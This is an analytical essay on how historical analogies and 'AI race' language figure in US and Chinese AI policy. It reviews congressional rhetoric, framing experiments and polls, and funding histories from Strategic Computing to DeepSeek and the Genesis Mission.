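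The speakers she quotes rarely compare AI with a past event. The clearest case is Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman. To explain why he did not expect AI companies to pause, he compared AI development to "the Gold Rush that we had in the Wild West", with no rules and few law enforcers. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker made a similar point without referring to a past event when they said that the genie was out of the bottle.

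Leach argues that such talk led senators to dismiss limits on AI as impossible. But comparing AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers is also a good argument for more law enforcement. Blumenthal had ruled out a pause, but a few weeks after making the comparison, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced AI.

Speakers who invoked AI nationalism gave more consistent advice, mostly against heavy regulation. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and Dally wanted any rules to preserve the American lead. Leach says in a footnote that the speakers' view of countries as natural rivals resembles a theory that guided American policy during the Cold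 War, though none of the passages she quotes mentions the Cold War.

Leach thinks the technology industry supplied these ideas and the senators took them up. The hearings can't establish that, because some senators held similar views long before. Ted Cruz, for example, warned at a 2016 hearing that the United States might cede leadership in AI to China and Russia.

Leach's themes also leave out several of the comparisons that matter most here. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the IAEA as a precedent for international rules, and the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested something like CERN for AI safety. Leach was looking for beliefs that many speakers shared and had no reason to list each precedent, so her paper can't show how common these comparisons were.

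### How race language became routine

The tone in Congress had changed by 2025. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* describes a Senate hearing that year at which Cruz and many others made beating China a top priority, and calls it "starkly different" from the Judiciary hearing of 2023. This may be partly because Republicans had won the Senate and Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee.

About a month later, Beall (2025) told the House committee on China that its members were "likely numb" to headlines about the AI race. By January 2026 at least one member of Congress was also tired of the phrase. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, published that April, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, calls it "commonplace" and worries that people repeat it without having a strategy.

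Both parties use the race to argue for things they want anyway. Roll Call gives these examples from Republicans:

- Andy Barr wanted more coal power for data centres.
- Brett Guthrie spoke of an "AI arms race" while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries.
- The White House wanted less regulation of AI companies.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the same race to attack the administration for letting companies sell some AI chips to China. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, cited it to support a bill that would make certain chips report their location. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the story of a race to "unlock" policies that Congress should judge on their merits. Companies use the story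 too. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Members of Congress share this language but disagree widely about AI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after their offices objected. Even so, a split that large suggests that talk of a race has not led members to agree on what to do about AI.

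### Counting analogies separately

Nobody seems to have published a count of named historical analogies for AI in news coverage or in Congress since 2023, though one may exist. Hatz's review of 43 works comes closest, but it covers research papers and policy reports. She also searched for terms such as "IAEA" and "CERN" and kept only works that drew on nuclear history, so her total doesn't measure what share of writing about AI uses nuclear comparisons.

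A better count would need clearer categories, such as those Stone (2026) proposes for metaphors and analogies in AI policy in *Narrative Frames*. He grouped 685 metaphors from an existing database, checked the groups against 82 studies of political language, and ended up with 49 frames. His scheme separates war, which has an enemy and ends in victory or defeat, from race, which has rules and a finish line. Both word searches group the two together, and the phrase "arms race" blends them.

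Stone has no category for named historical cases, so a coder would probably have to file "Sputnik moment" under race or war and lose the reference to 1957. He also has not yet tested whether two people using his categories would label the same text the same way. Without that test, a rise in one category might only mean that a different person did the labelling.

Researchers could extend a scheme like his by also asking whether a statement presents AI as a contest, which past case it names, if any, and what policy the speaker links to it. The table applies these questions to four real statements.

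| Statement | Contest? | Source case | Policy attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Wright, energy secretary: "The AI race is the second Manhattan project" | Yes | Manhattan Project | None stated |
| John Moolenaar, House Republican: "We are in a new Cold War" | Yes | Cold War | Keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies |
| Richard Blumenthal: AI is like the Gold Rush | Yes | Gold Rush | Don't expect a pause |
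| Brett Guthrie: the US "is in an AI arms race with China" | Yes | None | Waive some environmental rules |

The existing methods can find a remark without recording the historical comparison in it. Schiff's list would catch Wright's sentence, from The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*, for the words "AI race", but would not record its reference to the Manhattan Project. Moolenaar made his remark while opening the hearing at which Beall testified, according to AP News' *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). Both word searches would probably catch it, but they would count it together with Guthrie's, which names no past case.

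Coders would also have to note whether the speaker accepts the comparison. A word search would count an article headlined "No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment" as another use of the Sputnik analogy, even though the article argues against it.

### Frequency and influence

Even a perfect count would be limited evidence that an analogy changed a decision. It could help establish whether a comparison came before a decision. It could also show which precedents people rarely mention, and so which policies they may not be considering.

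It could not show that common comparisons are persuasive. Politicians often repeat phrases because their audience already agrees with them, and a phrase that everyone uses may lose much of its effect, as Moore feared. A rare comparison can matter more if it reaches the right person. Very few people read the memos about Korea that Khong studied, but some of those readers were deciding whether to go to war.

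Imbrie and colleagues warned that news coverage centred on competition could undermine international cooperation on AI standards and safety. They may be right, but they measured only the coverage. DeepSeek's release of its model in January 2025 gave politicians a reason both to mention Sputnik and to ask for more spending, so mentions and requests would have risen together even if the comparison had persuaded nobody. To isolate the comparison's effect, researchers have to control who hears which message, as one team did when it emailed different versions to state legislators.

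## Experiments and polls on analogies and race messages

Psychologists were running experiments on historical comparisons long before anyone applied one to AI. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented international crisis. Some students read a version with reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees escaping in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state. These details were irrelevant to the decision, but the students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

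Gilovich found the same weakness in people judging their own specialty. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. The samples were too small to measure the effect precisely, but the coaches' ratings give reason to doubt that expertise protects people from misleading comparisons.

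Like Sputnik, DeepSeek's release came from a communist rival and embarrassed American experts. But a senator can't tell from these similarities whether the policies the United States adopted in 1958 in response to Sputnik would suit AI.

### Who plays which part

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, its supporters compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, and its opponents warned of another Vietnam. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that an analogy had led the United States into war. Their experiments tested a narrower question. In the first two days of the war, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler, and then to match President Bush, the United States and several other countries to their closest counterparts in the Second World War.

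It made sense to match Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with its earlier self, or Bush with Winston Churchill and the United States with Britain. Of the 42 students whose answers the researchers could compare, 34 (81%) chose one of these pairings. This fits Gentner's theory that people carry over connected relations rather than separate facts.

Spellman and Holyoak then gave 76 other students one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases. The emphasis changed the part that students gave their own country. Among those who read the history that stressed Roosevelt and America, 11 chose that pair and one chose Churchill and Britain. Among those who read the history that stressed Churchill and Britain, 11 chose that pair and two chose Roosevelt and America.

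The students had to accept the Hitler comparison before they began, and they did not have to say whether the United States should fight. Many also knew too little history to use the comparison. In the first experiment, 41 of the 122 students gave no match for Bush, the United States or both.

The choice of roles also matters when people compare AI to the Manhattan Project. If a speaker casts China as wartime Germany, listeners who think of the fear of a German bomb will probably want to go faster. They may care more about guarding secrets if the speaker casts China as the Soviet Union and they think of Soviet spies.

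### Testing a named lesson

Newer experiments have tested whether a lesson from the past changes what people expect to happen next. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) had participants read either that the Versailles Treaty of 1919 led to the Second World War by treating Germany too harshly, or that the Munich Agreement of 1938 did so by giving way to Hitler. Participants then read an invented newspaper article that described the American approach to the nuclear deal with Iran as either tough or conciliatory. The researchers presented the two readings as separate studies so that fewer people would guess the purpose.

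People who apply these lessons should expect toughness to backfire after reading about Versailles, and conciliation to backfire after reading about Munich. In the first study, 132 mostly Belgian students estimated how likely Iran was to do various things. Their answers were converted to a score from −100 to 100, with higher scores for more hopeful expectations. Students who had read about Versailles averaged 8 if the United States had been conciliatory and −12 if it had been tough. Those who had read about Munich averaged −12 if it had been conciliatory and −8 if it had been tough. These results roughly match the prediction, though mostly because of the Versailles group.

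When the researchers repeated the study with 392 British adults, the averages no longer showed this pattern. Participants were on average 6 or 7 points more hopeful about conciliation than about toughness, whichever lesson they had read.

The team ran two more studies, on the war against Islamic State and the Catalan independence referendum, and then pooled all four. The lesson shifted predictions by 0.08 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The shift was about 0.24 among people whose knowledge of the current situation was one standard deviation below average.

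The lessons probably had even less influence on what people wanted done. In the Belgian study, average approval of the American policy was between 3.7 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale in all four groups. The difference between more and less knowledgeable people could still matter for AI, because many voters and politicians know little about it.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

A famous set of experiments found much larger effects, but with a metaphor that was not historical. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked people how an invented city, Addison, should deal with rising crime. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, and both groups saw the same crime statistics. In the second experiment, with 347 people, the texts differed only in that word. About 71% of those who read "beast" proposed stronger enforcement, compared with about 54% of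 those who read "virus". The researchers found that the metaphor made more difference than whether people were Democrats or Republicans.

Most participants thought the statistics, rather than the metaphor, had influenced them. The effect also depended on where the metaphor appeared in the report. In an experiment with 185 people, a metaphor at the start affected which information they wanted to see next. A metaphor at the end had no such effect in another experiment with 190 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand whatever they read afterwards. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that metaphors also swayed people who chose from a list of solutions instead of inventing their own.

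The experiments had no version without a metaphor. If more "beast" readers than "virus" readers wanted enforcement, "beast" could have raised support for it, "virus" could have lowered it, or both. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) therefore added a version that called crime "a problem". It also tried removing other phrases that could support either metaphor, such as the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened".

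Steen and his colleagues found no effect from the metaphor in four experiments. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth large enough to look for one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that Americans' views on crime had shifted, which changes how researchers should choose and interpret the answers they offer. In two new experiments, they again found that the metaphors influenced people's responses. The effect may well be real, but it seems to depend on the wording of the text, the answers offered and public opinion at the time.

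### Three messages about an arms race

One American experiment came close to testing the Manhattan Project analogy for AI. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 adults. Everyone first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. The control group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read one additional message:

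- **The nationalist message** argued that the United States should invest more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a White House official who compared China's work on AI with America's success in building nuclear weapons and called it "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
- **The war-risk message** warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
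- **The common-humanity message** gave the same warning, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that researchers could use AI for the good of the world if they managed it properly.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the war-risk message measurably changed the ratings, and only for the statement on military investment.

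Zhang and Dafoe write that this message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". The change shown in the appendix is much smaller than it would be if about a quarter of the participants had changed their minds, as that figure suggests. The researchers scored answers from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree") and gave "don't know" answers the overall average. The table gives the military investment results, with average scores calculated from the published answers.

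| Message | Agree | Disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.61 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 |

The average fell from 0.61 to 0.45, a drop of 27% when calculated from the unrounded averages. That percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The share of people who agreed fell by 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6.

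The war-risk message's success is also hard to explain, because the common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and didn't work. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared three messages with the control on two questions, making six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one "significant" result would still be about one in four.

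The nationalist message is the most relevant because it used a named historical case, the Manhattan Project. It did not increase support for military investment, and the average score was slightly lower than in the control group. But this is weak evidence that the analogy has no effect. The message combined it with an argument for more spending and a leaked memo, and all participants had already read about an arms race. In the message, China also had the role that America had in the 1940s, whereas most politicians who use the analogy want the United States to have that role again.

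The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect. Under a common rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if each group has about 16/d² people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 people in each group, enough to have that chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18. Detecting an effect of 0.08, the size Ghilani and her colleagues found for historical lessons, would have required about 2,500 people in each group.

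### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test messages on lawmakers rather than the public. They sent each of about 7,300 state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email stressed either competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or only background about the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

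*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that engagement was 34% higher with stories and 28% higher with expert information than with the background email. An office counted as engaged if somebody clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI. The researchers judge the two approaches equally effective. Legislators also responded equally to the competition and ethics emails, regardless of party.

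These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many offices responded to the background email. A 34% increase would raise 3 responses per 100 offices to about 4, or 30 per 100 to about 40.

Some of the increase may have come from the links rather than the messages. The background email linked to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet, which a busy reader might find more useful. The experiment also can't show whether mentioning competition with China is better than using no frame, because every email used one of the two frames. It does suggest that race language had no special appeal to state legislators in 2021, although ChatGPT did not yet exist and far fewer politicians were talking about AI.

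A click on the link also doesn't show how a legislator will vote. An assistant may have clicked it, or an opponent of regulation may have wanted to know what its supporters were saying. A legislator risks almost nothing by reading a fact sheet, but a vote can anger party leaders, donors or constituents. The emails may have put AI on some legislators' agendas, but a legislator who is interested in AI could vote either to subsidise it or to restrict it.

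Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The second result fits Ghilani's finding that historical lessons had more effect on people who knew less about the issue.

### Metaphors, humanlike language and warnings

Researchers have tested other ways of describing AI. In December 2022 the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how advocates can explain social issues, tested seven metaphors for AI in interviews with 50 people: an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists international competition among the narratives that make AI hard for ordinary people to understand.

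All seven comparisons explained how AI can reproduce bias, and none referred to a historical event. Interviews like these can show whether people understand a comparison, but 50 people are too few to measure how much it changes opinion. FrameWorks Institute also ran survey experiments with 7,867 adults, in which some people read a message and the control group read nothing. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the metaphor or from the facts presented with it. To isolate the metaphor's effect, the researchers would have needed another group that read the same facts without it.

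Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared articles that used humanlike language about AI with versions of the same articles that avoided it. In one version, for example, nobody understands how AI models "think", and in the other nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. They asked 815 Americans about AI before and after reading, including about job losses, safety testing and whether humans might lose control.

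The humanlike wording made little or no difference. A separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles that warned of severe dangers from AI. One article suggested that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Nobody can tell how much that comparison contributed, because it came with several pages of other warnings.

The contrast suggests that what an article argues matters more than how it describes AI, at least after one reading. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up if people saw the same language for months or years. Their study also tested words such as "think", which may be too familiar to affect anyone. "Manhattan Project" refers to a specific historical event, and could have a larger effect on people who know that history.

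### What voters want from the race

Polls can show whether voters share the priorities of politicians who talk about a race, but they can't establish that an analogy changed anyone's mind. The belief behind the Sputnik comparison, that a rival is ahead, is already common. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that June and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

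Fewer people, about 43%, said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 34% said it was somewhat important and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe that China was ahead (43% to 30%), but less likely to think American leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%). If people wanted the United States to lead mainly because they were alarmed by a rival's lead, Democrats should have been more likely than Republicans to consider American leadership important.

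Age made an even larger difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% said American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Many in the older group grew up during the space race, which may partly explain this, but they also differ from younger Americans in many other ways.

The size of the gap between the countries may depend partly on how the question is worded. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report, the 2018 survey asked each participant to rate only one of the two countries. About 46% rated American AI research above average or best in the world, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly. Pew asked people to compare the two countries directly, and three times as many chose China as chose the United States. China's reputation has probably also risen since 2018,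 which could explain some of the difference.

Wording matters even more when a question includes a trade-off. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned that risk.

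In March 2025 the same firm had found majorities for both stricter rules at home and keeping America's lead over China. People can want both until a question makes them choose. Zhang and Dafoe's participants also saw little conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on one policy barely predicted their view on the other. A politician who wants to win the race and one who wants to regulate AI can therefore each cite a poll that appears to support them.

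The forced-choice question is also biased. It assumes that stricter rules would slow American companies, which supporters of regulation often dispute, and it describes losing the lead as possible rather than certain. A question stating that China would gain a military advantage might well produce a different majority.

Polls offer much less information about the cooperative precedents. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked how much people trusted various organisations, including "intergovernmental research organizations (e.g., CERN)", to manage AI in the public interest. That option averaged 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.06 for the United Nations and 1.05 for the US federal government. Mentioning CERN may have raised the score, or people may simply trust scientists more than politicians. University researchers also scored well when the survey asked whom people trusted to develop AI.

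### The public, legislators and senior officials

No published experiment appears to have compared a warning about Chinese AI that mentions Sputnik with the same warning without it. The best guess about how the public would respond therefore comes from Ghilani's studies of other political events. On an evenly divided issue, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would change the views of about 3 people in 100. That could matter in a close election if the effect lasted, but participants in these experiments usually answered within minutes of reading a message. Outside a laboratory, they would also hear from people who disagreed with it.

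The evidence about legislators comes from one experiment, which measured whether they paid attention. Researchers could learn more by sending legislators different briefings on a real bill and recording who later sponsored it or voted for it. Those records are public, but any effect of one briefing would be hard to detect because many other pressures affect a vote.

None of these researchers tested senior officials, and the results could support opposite guesses about how much analogies influence them. Ghilani's results suggest that officials who know a subject well will rely less on analogies, but Gilovich's coaches were experts and still gave weight to irrelevant comparisons. Officials also argue with colleagues who know other precedents, as George Ball did over Vietnam, and they hear the same comparisons for years rather than once.

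An average effect also wouldn't reliably predict what one president will do. Researchers can't run randomized experiments on presidents, so the evidence about senior officials has to come from records of particular decisions.

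## Case histories of public funding

Governments announce spending programmes on known dates and publish at least part of their budgets, so funding decisions are among the easiest to trace. Once a programme has ended, historians can also find out what the money bought and sometimes read the private papers.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers with something like human intelligence. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their electronics, from vacuum tubes to chips. The Japanese engineers wanted a new kind of machine, in which many processors would work together to run logic programs. In such programs, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them.

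Americans took the plan seriously because Japanese companies had recently overtaken theirs in memory chips. In a popular 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States would fall behind without a similar national effort. Their warning used the race frame, with Japan as a current rival, and did not depend on a historical analogy. But the episode tests whether a foreign advance increases funding at home, as people who declare a Sputnik moment usually expect.

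The main American response came from DARPA, the defence research agency set up (as ARPA) after Sputnik. In 1983 DARPA began a programme called Strategic Computing, and it later hired two historians, Roland and Shiman, to write about the programme. Their book, *Strategic Computing* (2002), draws on interviews and internal papers. DARPA never gave them full access to its files, and they found more and better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements.

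Their account makes it unlikely that Japan gave DARPA the idea. Robert Kahn took over the agency's computing office in 1979 on the condition that its budget grow. He believed that chips, computer architecture and AI were ready for major advances. In the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan, he asked DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, for much more money. Cooper decided that the Japanese programme was not a major threat but offered "a potent political lever" for getting new funds.

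Judging by the drafts, officials were probably using Japan and the Soviet Union to justify the research. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, justified its budget by the competition with Japan, which he expected to spend five times as much as the United States on some AI technology. In the next version, in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main rival, but the three research fields were the same.

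The American programme took a few features from the Japanese one. Its final plan, of October 1983, promised "new-generation" computing and aimed at machine intelligence. But the plan's most distinctive part was three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. Cooper had insisted on them because he thought Congress would not pay for research with no clear use.

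Roland and Shiman name four causes of Strategic Computing: Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, President Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese announcement, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of them, but they say the Japanese threat alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet one. Japan therefore probably had more effect on the votes than on DARPA's wish for a programme. Cooper's opinion calls for more caution than the drafts, because the historians interviewed participants in the 1990s, after the Japanese programme had disappointed, and he may have remembered being calmer than he was.

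The alarm had a clearer effect on American companies. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a computer science laboratory at MIT, wrote to the heads of computer firms when he learned of the Japanese plan. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in early 1982. They founded a research consortium, MCC, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. American rivals had seldom pooled research, partly because they feared antitrust law, while Japan's ministry had brought competing firms together for years. MCC copied that arrangement, though mostly with private money.

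DARPA spent $1.0 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993 but did not achieve machine intelligence. It never turned the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant into the products it had promised. Its managers gradually shifted the programme towards very fast parallel computers, where it had more success. Kahn had also overlooked the personal computer, and companies competing in that market soon funded far more research than DARPA did.

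Japan's Fifth Generation programme ended in 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, they built five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors. A New York Times report, reproduced by San José State University, said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

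The United States spent more than twice as much on Strategic Computing as Japan had spent on the programme that helped justify it. As with the missile gap, the rival proved much less formidable than it had looked. Some of the American spending was still useful, because research on parallel computing was worth doing whether or not Japan succeeded.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On 20 July 2017 China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In a 2018 book, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, popularised the idea that these games were China's "Sputnik moment".

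The match in Wuzhen came too late to have started the plan. The science minister had already said in March that officials were drafting it, and the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the final text by 8 July, six weeks after Ke's last game. The authorities also stopped broadcasters from showing the match live, which suggests they did not want to use it to alarm the public.

Lee's defeat in 2016 is a better candidate, but China had already begun making AI policy by then. In July 2015 the government had listed AI among the priorities of Internet Plus, a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy. Four government agencies published a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, two months after Lee lost, but they had probably begun writing it before his defeat.

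Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians and opened the way for new funding. This is a second-hand account of private events from people whose field benefited, but it fits the dates and is more evidence than exists for most of these cases. The match may well have made senior leaders more ambitious about a policy that officials had started for other reasons, including slower growth and an ageing workforce. The White House had also published two reports on AI in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners a foreign example to match.

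None of this shows that a comparison with Sputnik changed anything. Politicians who watched a computer beat a Go champion could have decided that AI mattered without thinking about Sputnik. The plan borrows little from the American response to Sputnik. It covers factories, hospitals, courts and cities, and sets targets for the size of the AI industry that rise from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. Such staged targets are normal in Chinese industrial policy. "Sputnik moment" is mainly observers' name for the episode, which American readers would understand at once.

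The plan then caused alarm in the United States. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which presented the contest over AI as at least as important as the space race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI later rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Companies that sold AI to the military had pressed for such increases by pointing to China. But the Pentagon also had reason to buy more AI simply because the technology was improving quickly, so the larger request is weak evidence that the space-race comparison influenced it.

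Chinese officials now prefer other comparisons. The country's main economic planning agency has written in the state newspaper People's Daily that AI is a "transformative technology" like the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those precedents suggest spreading AI widely rather than reaching one goal first, and recent policy takes that approach. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the initiative mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore" paths to developing it.

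There is no sign that comparing AI with electricity led China to this policy. The initiative closely follows Internet Plus, which is ten years older, and China has other reasons to favour wide use of AI. It has strong manufacturers and plenty of industrial data, while American export controls limit its supply of the chips that a bid for AGI would need. The comparison does describe the policy well, and it may help local officials understand what Beijing wants from them.

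### DeepSeek

The dates leave even less room for the Sputnik analogy in the decisions that surrounded DeepSeek's R1 model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal President Biden's order on AI |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and President Trump revokes the order on his first day in office |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres |
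| 23 January | Trump orders his staff to write an AI Action Plan |
| 26 January | Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| 27 January | Chuck Schumer repeats the phrase in the Senate, and Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

Andreessen made his remark six days after the order was revoked on 20 January, so it cannot have caused the revocation. R1 is not a plausible cause of the repeal or of Stargate either, because Trump's party had promised the repeal six months earlier and builders were already working on Stargate's first site, in Texas, in 2024. Stargate was also a private investment, although Trump announced it at the White House. DeepSeek had released an earlier model, V3, in December, so some people in Washington may already have been worried about the company, but that was before the Sputnik comparison became popular.

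David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used the analogy to defend these decisions, saying that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. He was using an event to justify an earlier choice, but if his argument persuaded anyone in Congress to oppose new rules, it could still have affected later votes.

The analogy could also have affected later spending decisions. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress paid for a space agency and for thousands of students. Schumer asked for similar investment after R1, but he and three other senators had already proposed in May 2024 that federal spending on non-military AI research rise to at least $32 billion a year. Congress has not provided anything close to that. In May 2025 the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, by more than half, while protecting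 its work on AI. Congress kept most of the money, but the proposal suggests that the administration did not take the lesson of 1958 seriously.

R1 may have had more effect on support for open models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek had given its model away, and many Americans worried that developers around the world would come to rely on Chinese models. The Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models. The next month the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a research institute in Seattle to build open models for scientists. The link is plausible because R1's openness was unusual and both measures supported open models. However, the institute won the money through an existing programme for research equipment, and it had been making open models for more than a year before R1 appeared. The concern also came directly from DeepSeek's success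 and did not depend on a comparison with Sputnik.

### From a Manhattan Project for AGI to the Genesis Mission

The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI was circulating in Washington well before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one in November 2024. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. This is a rare record of someone privately using the analogy to ask for public money, and the request seems to have failed.

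The commission sent its version to Congress, which did not create the programme. But the comparison appealed to the Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, one of the original project's sites. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission and put Wright's department in charge.

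The dates are therefore consistent with the commission having inspired the order, but the order's contents are not. The table compares the order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), with the wartime project and the commission's proposal.

| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI, before China gets it | Faster scientific research with the help of AI |
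| Who does the work | The Army and its contractors | AI, cloud and data-centre companies | National laboratories, other agencies, universities and companies |
| Special powers | Top priority for scarce supplies | A "DX" rating, which also gives priority for supplies | None beyond existing law |
| Secrecy | Workers know only what their jobs require | Left open | Vetting and classification rules, alongside open data and published results |
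| Foreign partners | Britain and Canada | Left open | Scientific collaboration where officials see opportunities |
| Money | $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 dollars | Multiyear funding, with no sum | No sum |

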